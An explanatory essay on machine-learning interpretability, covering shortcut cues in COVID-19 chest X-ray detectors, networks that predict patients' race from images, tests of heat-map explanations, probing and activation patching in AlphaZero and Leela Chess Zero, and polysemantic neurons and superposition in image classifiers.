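Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained detectors using positive X-rays all from one source and negative ones all from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated what such detectors rely on. Their paper appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2021 (Allen School, 2021). Few teams had released their trained networks, so DeGrave and his colleagues built a representative model from the published descriptions and audited hundreds of versions of it, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

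DeGrave and colleagues built their first collection in the usual way, with 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Their second collection had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays, all from the region of Valencia in Spain, and they expected it to contain fewer spurious cues. They trained detectors on each collection and tested them on both. Using X-rays from a single region did not solve the problem, because the AUC fell for both collections when the detectors were tested on the other one, from 0.992 to 0.76 in one case and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other.

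The researchers checked two other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks, which some people expected to be less prone to shortcuts, showed the same drop. The original networks also showed it when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so the drop wasn't due to the two collections defining the disease differently.

Outside testing shows that something is wrong but not what it is. To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues drew heat maps with expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that replaces the single baseline with many:

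score of pixel i = average over x′ and α of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i, taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

Here x is the X-ray, x′ is a negative X-ray drawn at random from the training data, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. A black pixel no longer scores 0 automatically, because most of the baselines are not black in the same place. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on a published figure, the corners of the picture, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists routinely use to look for COVID-19. Given the watermark experiment, a highlighted marker is weak evidence by itself that the model relies on it, because a heat map may highlight a marker only because it is conspicuous.

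### Generated X-rays and edited ones

A counterfactual image is a copy of a picture, altered so that the network classifies it differently. Ideally, the copy differs from the original only in what changes the network's answer, so comparing the two reveals the cue. DeGrave and colleagues generated theirs with CycleGAN, a system that trains four networks together. One generator, G, makes negative X-rays look positive, and another, F, makes positive ones look negative. The other two networks are trained to distinguish generated X-rays from real ones, while the generators are trained to produce X-rays that these networks mistake for real.

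With no other requirement, G could turn every patient's X-ray into the same convincing positive one. CycleGAN therefore adds a penalty if a trip there and back fails to restore the original:

cycle error = average of |F(G(x)) − x| + average of |G(F(y)) − y|

where x is a negative X-ray and y a positive one. This discourages needless changes but doesn't forbid them.

The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. They also added or removed left and right markers and changed the brightness along the borders, which depends on how the patient stood and how the technician took the picture. But the generators had learned from the two sets of X-rays, not from the detectors, so their changes show how the sets differ, which may include differences the detectors don't use. DeGrave and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the generated X-rays to the detectors,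 which reliably classified them as the opposite of the originals, so the changes must have included cues the detectors used. Since the lungs, markers and borders all changed at once, this test can't show which of them affected the classification.

Editing by hand can. The researchers exchanged the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, and in another negative X-ray they moved the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive ones. They recorded the detector's output as log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of COVID-19. Converted back into probabilities, the results are:

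| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray given the positive one's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Positive X-ray given the negative one's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative X-ray with shoulders moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

A new marker raised the model's estimate of one patient's chance of having COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost even. As a control, the researchers repeated each edit 1,000 times with random patches of the same size. No random patch lowered the positive X-ray's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative X-ray's score more than the marker did. The PilotNet researchers reported no such control when they tested their heat maps.

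These figures are for individual X-rays, and none of the three edits pushed the probability past 50%. The detector evidently relied on the markers and the position of the shoulders, but it also used other features, some of which may have been real signs of disease.

### Cues that pass an outside test

A spurious cue lowers a detector's score on outside data only if the cue stops working there. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction the X-ray beam had passed through the body. These networks scored at least 0.949 on the collection they had not trained on. If men had COVID-19 more often than women in both places, a detector could score higher in both by recognising men, and outside testing would not distinguish this from recognising the disease. They conclude that only a minority of their COVID-19 detectors' performance came from real signs of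 disease. This is a reasonable inference from the halved outside performance and the cues that carry over, but they did not measure the share.

Zech and colleagues describe a cue, the chest tube, that might work at almost any hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" often show one. A network that detects tubes might therefore pass a test on X-rays from other hospitals, but in an emergency department it could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis because they don't have a tube yet.

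DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that each hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative X-rays, and that changing the data had made far more difference than changing the network's design. Developers can also check the data for shortcuts before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses networks called "detectives" that each respond to one quality of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, that quality is a possible shortcut. The detectives found both sharpness and contrast cues in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method can only find cues that someone has built a detective for.

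### Reading race from an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task that radiologists generally believed to be impossible. Nobody has identified the cue these networks use, whereas a metal token is easy to recognise once someone has pointed it out. On chest X-rays from the collections used in training, the AUCs for Asian, Black and White patients ranged from 0.97 to 0.99. On collections from other hospitals, they were still between 0.91 and 0.98. Networks also did well on CT scans of the chest (0.87 to 0.96) and on mammograms (0.81).

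Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social and legal category, not a genetic one. They looked for something in the body or the health record that might go with it in the images:

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Body size | X-rays, within groups of similar body-mass index | 0.92–0.99 |
| Breast density | Density and age, without the mammogram | 0.61 |
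| Disease | Diagnoses alone, in two collections | 0.61 and 0.57 |
| Disease | X-rays on which doctors had found nothing | 0.91–0.95 |
| Bone density | X-rays with the brightest areas clipped, in two collections | 0.96 and 0.94 |
| Several together | Age, sex, disease and body size | 0.65 |

The tests on matched groups are more convincing. Body-mass index is a single number, whereas an X-ray shows where the fat and muscle are, so the 0.55 is weak evidence of what a network could learn from body shape. A score of 0.92 or more among people of similar body-mass index is harder to attribute to body shape. In the same paper, however, the network's AUC was only 0.75 after training on a collection with equal rates of disease. Disease may therefore contribute more than the diagnoses alone suggest, although balancing a collection can also lower the score by leaving fewer X-rays to train on.

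To find out where the information was, the researchers used filters with an adjustable spatial-frequency cut-off to split each X-ray into gradual changes of brightness and fine detail. In a simplified example, a row of pixels has brightnesses of 10, 14, 30 and 34. Averaging neighbouring pairs gives the gradual part, 12, 12, 32 and 32. Subtracting these averages from the original values gives the fine detail, −2, 2, −2 and 2. Networks trained on the gradual part did well until the X-rays were badly blurred, and networks trained on the fine detail did well even on images that the team's radiologists could not recognise as X-rays.

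Cropping was no more successful. The researchers divided the X-rays into a 3-by-3 grid, and removing any one piece made little difference. In most cases, one piece alone was enough to score almost as well as with the whole image. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels, and predictions were still better than chance at 4 by 4. Strong noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. When the researchers covered the regions that heat maps had marked as important, the AUC was still at least 0.67.

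The results are equally consistent with the network using many ordinary cues, each sufficient on its own, and with it using some unidentified property of the whole image. Like the two inputs of min(1, x₁ + x₂), the cues could substitute for one another, so removing them one at a time would make each look irrelevant.

### Whether the image or the patient carries the cue

Some of those cues might come from the way hospitals take and process X-rays, as they did for pneumonia. Gichoya and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. The networks worked at other hospitals, they worked when all the images came from one type of equipment, and in two of the collections staff had examined everyone in the same places by the same process, "presumably independently of race". This is hard to verify. At Mount Sinai, staff used portable scanners for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department,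 so the type of scanner unintentionally indicated how ill a patient was. The race networks also did worse on re-digitised chest X-rays, which suggests either that they relied partly on how the images were made or only that the copies were poorer.

The evidence for indirect cues is clearer in ultrasound videos of the heart. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks could predict age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. They predicted race less well, and those predictions did not carry over reliably. Further experiments suggested that the networks were predicting known differences between the groups of patients and inferring race from those. This may not be true of chest X-rays, where predictions of race did carry over to other institutions. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs* that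 models can also learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

These experiments show that a network can learn to predict race when someone trains it to, but not that a network trained to find disease relies on race. Gichoya and colleagues mention earlier findings that chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black patients and women as healthy more often than White patients and men, and they write that models "appear to make use of this capability". The earlier findings are compatible with that, but a model could also make more mistakes for one group because the group's X-rays or labels differ in quality. Testing reliance would mean changing only the racial cue in an X-ray, which nobody can do without knowing what the cue is. The researchers recommend that developers record patients' race where possible and compare a model's errors between groups, which doesn't require anyone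 to identify the cue.

### Looking for a cue without knowing what it is

Pomerleau suspected the grass only after his vehicle had swerved, and the evaluators of the wolf classifier knew about the snow from the start. A hospital engineer who receives a finished model has neither a visible failure to investigate nor advance knowledge of what the model wrongly relies on. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations would help such an engineer detect the problem.

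The researchers added a cue to one category of images in a set of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. The cue was a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that lacked it and that the model had assigned to other categories, then counted how many the model switched to the cue's category. They called a model spurious if more than 85% switched and normal if fewer than 10% did.

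They then compared heat maps with an ideal map that marked only the planted cue. The scores below are for the tag. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical, and unrelated pictures score close to 0. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of a picture.

| Pictures and model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, model relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
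| Hands, model ignores tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, model relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, model ignores tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

All four methods marked the tag whether or not the model relied on it, and on the dog photographs the gradient maps marked it more strongly when the model ignored it. Clark and colleagues later saw the same pattern with their watermark. All four methods struggled with the blurred background even when the researchers knew what to look for, although the blur covered a definite part of each picture.

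Someone who doesn't suspect a tag may also look only at pictures without one. A heat map of such a picture can't mark the tag, and at best it will look strange. For hand X-rays, the guided backpropagation maps of the faulty model and the normal one had a similarity of 0.75, so the faulty model's maps didn't look very strange. The other methods' maps differed more, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, but an engineer with only one model has no second set of maps to compare.

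Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants learned beforehand that the model might rely on spurious cues. The median answers were:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
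|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how much a model's output depends on a property the user names, such as the presence of a tag. It was the only explanation that led people to reject the faulty model, and only after a warning. That makes sense, because a user has to think of the tag before testing for it. People who saw heat maps rated the faulty model one point lower than the normal one, with or without a warning. But they still gave it a 3, the middle of the scale, so they did not clearly reject it.

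Ribeiro's students did much better with the wolf classifier, but the examples they saw included two visible mistakes that pointed to the snow. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score every kind of explanation on the same scale when the cue is unknown, and its full title includes the claim that some explanations may be effective. A score computed from the explanations can show that they contain a trace of the cue, but a study with people is needed to find out whether a person would notice it.

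### Heat maps beside a radiologist's marks

Doctors often judge a heat map by whether it marks the diseased area. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven heat-map methods with human experts on chest X-rays. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that Grad-CAM did best, but the maps from all seven methods differed significantly from the human benchmark. The review also describes an evaluation of eight methods for locating collapsed lungs and pneumonia, which concluded that heat maps need more scrutiny before anyone relies on them in medicine.

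A map that disagrees with radiologists may still be faithful to the model. If a pneumonia detector relies on a metal token in the image, a faithful map would highlight the token, not the pneumonia.

Measures that don't rely on a radiologist rank the heat-map methods differently. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) kept only the parts of a chest X-ray that a heat map ranked highest and measured how well the network could still make its prediction. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, worse than a random mask (0.683), while a version of integrated gradients scored 0.735. The maps that scored badly looked more focused and easier to interpret, and the paper advises caution with the measure. As in other deletion tests, a low score may result from the damage to the image as well as from a poor map.

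A heat map that highlights the lungs does not show that a model relies only on them. DeGrave's detectors produced such maps, yet changing the marker on one healthy patient's X-ray was enough to bring it close to a COVID-19 diagnosis. Some medical writers still treat a well-placed highlight as a sufficient explanation. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies* (2025), a review of the field, for example, credits COVID-19 imaging systems with "excellent interpretability" because they can display the lesions.

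## What AlphaZero learned about chess by playing itself

Most of the networks so far learned from labels or driving that people supplied, so they could pick up human ideas from the data. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, had no human examples to learn from. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how it started from the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues asked whether its network had still formed ideas that a chess player would recognise, such as a threat or an unsafe king.

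### Learning from its own games

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and a number between −1 and 1 for the expected result of the game. The search uses these outputs to simulate continuations. Each simulation follows a promising line for some moves, and the network evaluates the position it reaches. The search then spends more time on the moves that have turned out well. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before every move.

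The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so its results can serve as training targets. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search spends 160, 560 and 80 of its 800 simulations on them. The targets are then 20%, 70% and 10%. Training adjusts the weights so that the network gives these probabilities without searching, and so that its predicted result matches the game's actual result. A better network improves the search, which then produces better targets.

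The weights were random at the start, so the first games were random too. McGrath and colleagues trained the network for a million steps, and every 1,000 steps the latest version took over playing new games. They saved copies of the network during training and studied them without the search. The network is convolutional and has 20 layers. Each layer outputs 16,384 activations, 256 for each of the 64 squares.

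### Reading concepts with a linear probe

A probe is a simple model that tries to read a chosen property out of a network's activations. A linear probe uses a weighted sum:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations of one layer. Researchers fit the probe's weights w and the constant b so that g(z) matches the concept's true value as closely as possible, without changing the network's own weights. For yes-or-no concepts, they pass the sum through a function that turns it into a probability. McGrath and colleagues also penalised large probe weights, which forces the probe to use few activations. A probe this simple can't do much chess analysis, so if it predicts a concept well, the network has probably already done most of the computation needed to work out that concept.

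The true values came from formulas. Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, has hand-written functions that score such things as king safety and threats, and the researchers added 116 concepts of their own. They took positions from 100,000 human games, trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on others. For concepts with a numerical value, the score was:

r² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

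If the true values in three positions are 0, 2 and 4 and the probe gives 1, 2 and 3, its squared errors add up to 2. Guessing the average, 2, every time gives 8, so r² is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. For yes-or-no concepts, 50% accuracy scored 0 and 100% scored 1.

Most of the concepts were hard to read from any layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, probe scores rose quickly from layer to layer and usually levelled off past layer 10. The longer version of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), gives figures for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. Probes could barely predict this evaluation early in training, but the score began to climb substantially after 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps onwards r² was above 0.75 after ten layers.

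Three controls make it unlikely that the probes computed the concepts themselves. Probes trained directly on the input, or on an untrained network with random weights, scored low for many of the concepts that probes could predict from the trained network. Probes trained to predict random labels scored zero everywhere. A second training run from different random weights gave similar results.

Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were unreadable in every layer. Others, such as Stockfish's score for threats, were easiest to read in an early layer and harder to read in later ones. The later layers may have used that information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that can't be recovered with a weighted sum. So failing to read a concept from a layer doesn't prove that the network lacks it.

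McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In 12 of these, the probe's score was better for White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out an imminent capture because the search covers the next move anyway. The probe's higher scores suggest that AlphaZero's network had already factored in the capture.

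Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, gave some evidence that doesn't depend on probes. Before he saw the measurements, he looked through random samples of 100 games between successive versions of the network. He thought the version from 16,000 training steps valued the pieces only crudely, the version from 32,000 steps valued them well, and the version from 64,000 steps was better at evaluating king safety. The measurements followed the same order, with piece values the first concept to predict the network's expected result and king safety coming later.

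### A concept that the network never uses

A probe shows that information is present in the activations. It doesn't show that the network relies on it, just as a network that could name the hospital on an X-ray didn't prove that the pneumonia detector used the hospital. Take a tiny network with two middle units. The activation h₁ is the player's lead in pieces, counted in pawns, and h₂ is 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The output is:

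y = 2·h₁ + 0·h₂

| | h₁ | h₂ | Probe for "both bishops" | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| h₂ changed to 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| h₁ changed to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The probe g = h₂ is right every time, so r² is 1, yet changing h₂ has no effect on the output. Something similar could easily happen in AlphaZero, because each layer copies the previous layer's activations and adds to them. Information can therefore pass through many layers even if no later layer uses it.

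A probe may also succeed by detecting something correlated with the concept. If players with both bishops usually have more squares to move to, the bishop probe will score well even if the network represents only the number of squares. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't reveal this, because the correlation holds there too. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge both problems and describe their results as correlations.

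Changing the position only partly solves the problem, because chess concepts depend on each other. If a queen stands between its own king and an enemy rook, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, so at least two concepts change at once. Researchers can instead change the activations directly, as in the table, but McGrath and colleagues warn that arbitrary values may put the network in a state it never reaches in play, where its output means little.

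### Copying activations from one position into another

Activation patching reduces that risk by taking the replacement values from a real run of the network on another position. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues used it on Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They wanted to know whether Leela's network considers future moves or only recognises good patterns. A knight fork, for example, attacks two pieces at once, and a network could favour forks for their shape without working out what happens next.

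They studied the network without its search, as McGrath and colleagues had done with AlphaZero. This version was trained on the search results of an earlier model, so it learned from self-play only indirectly. It is a transformer, a network that keeps a separate set of activations for each part of its input, in this case each square of the board, and uses a mechanism called attention to move information between the squares. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights and biases.

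The researchers started from 900,000 chess puzzles with a single winning first move. They kept those that Leela solved but a weaker version of it didn't, which left 22,500. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move if each player's turn counts as one. The knight move looks like a mistake unless one sees the rook move coming.

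Patching a puzzle took four steps:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the winning move.
2. Make a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, and run the network on the changed position. The researchers chose changes that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but in one layer replace the activations for one square with those from the changed position.
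4. Let the network finish, and record how far the log odds of the winning move have fallen.

In the two-unit example, copying h₂ from another position would leave the output at 6, whereas copying a different value of h₁ would change it. In Leela, the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. These are the average results for layer 10:

| Square patched | Fall in log odds | Effect on a probability of 50% |
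|---|---|---|
| Where the third move lands | 1.88 | Falls to 13% |
| The most influential of 61 other squares | 0.55 | Falls to 37% |

The comparison is strict because the researchers picked the most influential of the other squares separately for each puzzle. They excluded the square they had changed and the first move's destination square, since both were bound to matter. The changed square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's square became important in the middle layers, and the first move's square mattered most in the final ones.

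A square can matter to the network for reasons other than a future move there. In the example, h4 might matter because it is a weak point near Black's king. So Jenner and colleagues looked at how information left the square. Attention works through "heads", and each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, one for how strongly each square draws on each of the 64 squares. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the number for that connection to 0 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to 0 together had a much smaller effect.

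Other heads seemed to follow the moves of one kind of piece. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked information leaving that move's square through the rook heads, and they did the same for knights and bishops. In puzzles whose solution continued past the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for the wrong kind of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This is the best evidence that the network works out consequences, because if the square mattered only as a weak point, its effect should not depend so much on the heads for one kind of piece.

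Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the third move's square. It scores each square y by combining its activations with those of t, the square where the first move lands:

score(y) = (U·h_y)·(V·h_t) + c

Here h_y and h_t are lists of activations, and the tables U and V and the constant c are learned during training. The probe found the right square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The interventions had already shown that the network uses what is stored on that square, which the probe's accuracy alone could not show.

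These results apply only to difficult puzzles that Leela solves. Many of the puzzles begin with a sacrifice, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, which they would call search, or work out the exact procedure it follows. Patching one square at a time can also miss information stored on two squares if either copy is enough for the network. The copied activations are realistic, but their combination with activations from another position may not be.

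### Later studies of look-ahead

Leela's original network received earlier positions from the game as well as the current one, so changing a single piece would have required changing the game's history too. Jenner and colleagues therefore retrained it to use only the current position, which did not weaken it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses the retrained network.

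*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the same tests to "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network finds the winning move and then drops it. The paper concludes that the look-ahead mechanism still works in these puzzles, but that learned priors, roughly the network's habits about which moves are usually good, override it. If that is right, researchers could find the mechanism working normally and still wrongly predict the network's move.

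Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to describe more of the calculation. They replaced parts of Leela's network with sparse substitutes, in which only a few units are active at a time, and traced tactical considerations through them. They checked their findings by intervention and report that the network reasons about moves in parallel. This fits the design of the network's last stage, which scores each move using only the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches.

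The parts of a network that affect its behavior can also change while its weights stay the same. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines an eight-layer network at different settings of Elo, the usual rating of a chess player's strength. At higher settings, the attention heads that affect how the network handles knight forks are in deeper layers on average. A conclusion about forks based on only one setting may therefore be wrong at another.

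### Concepts that were missing from human games

A probe can only detect concepts that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) wanted to find concepts in AlphaZero that chess players did not yet have, and to teach them to some of the world's best players.

They began with the search. For a given position, AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play and rejects others. The researchers looked for a list of weights v, most of them 0, that scores the preferred line at least as high as the rejected ones at every step t:

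v·z_t(preferred) ≥ v·z_t(rejected)

Suppose a layer has three units. Two successive positions in the preferred line have activations (4, 1, 2) and (5, 3, 1), and the matching positions in a rejected line have (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 3). The weights (1, 0, 0) meet the condition because 4 is more than 1 and 5 is more than 2. The weights (0, 1, 0) fail at the first position, where 1 is less than 2. Weights that meet the condition represent a candidate concept, something the preferred line has more of. The researchers also reversed the condition to find things the preferred line has less of.

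A candidate concept then had to pass two filters. To test whether the concept was teachable, the researchers trained another AI system on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that system got better at such positions. To test whether the concept was new, they compared activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from grandmasters' games and kept only concepts containing information found in AlphaZero's games but not in the grandmasters'. They focused on two late layers where activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than those from the grandmasters' games. The input positions from AlphaZero's games varied in fewer directions than the grandmasters' positions, so the difference didn't simply come from more varied positions.

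In one position that illustrates a concept, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. This slow plan takes pressure off the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues loosely describe the concept as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and they warn that any label oversimplifies it. Players would already know every part of this idea, so "new" here may mean a new use of familiar concepts. The filter also covers only what appeared in the sampled games, not everything grandmasters know.

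Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. They solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied examples with AlphaZero's moves, and then solved more puzzles. Schut and colleagues report that all four did better after studying the examples. The percentages in an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), are consistent with each player getting 12 or 16 puzzles per phase. The smallest improvement would then be about one extra puzzle solved.

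One extra puzzle could easily be luck. If studying the examples had no effect, and each player was as likely to do worse as better, the chance that all four would improve is:

(½)⁴ = 1/16, or about 6%

This calculation leaves out the size of the improvements, but it shows that a count of only four people is weak evidence by itself. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and a proof of concept. The study suggests that players at this level can learn to find moves they had previously missed. It can't show how much an average grandmaster would gain, or whether the players would win more games.

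The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero. The grandmasters may therefore have learned the concepts, or only that AlphaZero tends to prefer surprising moves to obvious attacks. They may also have benefited from practice with this kind of puzzle. A second group of grandmasters could have tested these explanations by studying AlphaZero's moves in positions unrelated to the concepts before solving the same final puzzles. If that group had improved just as much, the concepts would not have been the reason.

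## The neuron that responded to both cats and cars

Researchers who use a probe start from a concept, such as king safety, but they can also start from one unit of a network and find out what it responds to. The best-known case is a unit in InceptionV1, a Google image classifier that Geirhos and colleagues tested under its other name, GoogLeNet. Researchers often call units neurons, and Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* gives this one's label as 4e:55. In 2020 a team reported that it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers later cited it as evidence that nobody could understand a network one neuron at a time. In October 2026 a member of that team, Nick Cammarata, argued that they had misread the neuron.

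### Collecting pictures and generating them

The simplest way to study a neuron is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and keep the ones that activate the neuron most. In a convolutional network, researchers can also crop each photograph to the area where the activation was highest. Real photographs are easy to look at, but the ones kept usually have several things in common. If the top nine all show dogs' heads on grass, the neuron may respond to snouts, fur or grass.

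The other way, called feature visualization, generates a picture that excites the neuron. A computer starts from random noise, works out how the neuron's activation would change with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels over and over:

new pixel = old pixel + step size × gradient

Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and only the pixels change. Left to itself, this procedure tends to produce a fine speckle that excites the neuron but means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty and look for the picture x that maximises:

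a(x) − λ·R(x)

a(x) is the neuron's activation, R(x) measures how unnatural the picture looks, for example how much neighbouring pixels differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Grass that merely accompanied the dogs should not appear in the result, because adding it would not raise the activation. But the researchers chose the penalty, so they partly determine what the picture looks like.

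A generated picture can also show only some of what a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron's activation is the larger of two scores, one for cats and one for cars. If the starting noise scores 0.2 for cats and 0.1 for cars, a small change to the car score doesn't affect the activation, so every step makes the picture more like a cat. Researchers can start from several pictures, or add a reward for differences between the results. With either method, a person still has to look at the pictures and decide what they have in common.

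### Why one ambiguous neuron mattered

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron, 4e:55, that responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*). They called neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic.

*Zoom In* otherwise treated neurons as the building blocks of vision networks, and held that researchers could understand these networks by following the weights from one neuron to the next. Polysemantic neurons make this much harder. Suppose a later neuron has a large positive weight from 4e:55. If 4e:55 responded only to cats, a researcher could conclude that cats excite the later neuron. But 4e:55 also responds to cars, so the weight could be there for either reason. Twenty neurons with two meanings each have 2²⁰ combinations of meanings, or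 more than a million.

Other neurons looked even harder to interpret. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that he and his colleagues found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Neurons in language models seemed no easier. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small one-layer language model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. That same year, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

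### Three features on two neurons

The leading explanation was superposition. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, and the idea is that a network with more features than neurons stores them as overlapping patterns of activation. Three features can share two neurons if their patterns point in directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

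The first number is what the feature adds to neuron 1, and the second is what it adds to neuron 2. A later neuron can read a feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's two numbers and adding the products. When only A is present, the reading for A is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, but the reading for B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5 instead of 0, an error called interference.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
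|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ReLU turns the negative readings into 0, so a feature that appears alone comes through perfectly. When two features appear together, each comes through at half strength, and when all three appear, they cancel out. Whether a network can tolerate this depends on how often features coincide. If each feature appears independently in 1% of pictures, two or more coincide in only about 0.03% of pictures, compared with 50% if each appears in half of them.

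Astral Codex Ten explains the idea with five concepts on two neurons. Neighbouring concepts' directions would be 72 degrees apart, so each concept would produce a false reading of 0.31 for its two nearest neighbours. A ReLU wouldn't remove this error because it is positive, so the network would also need a threshold.

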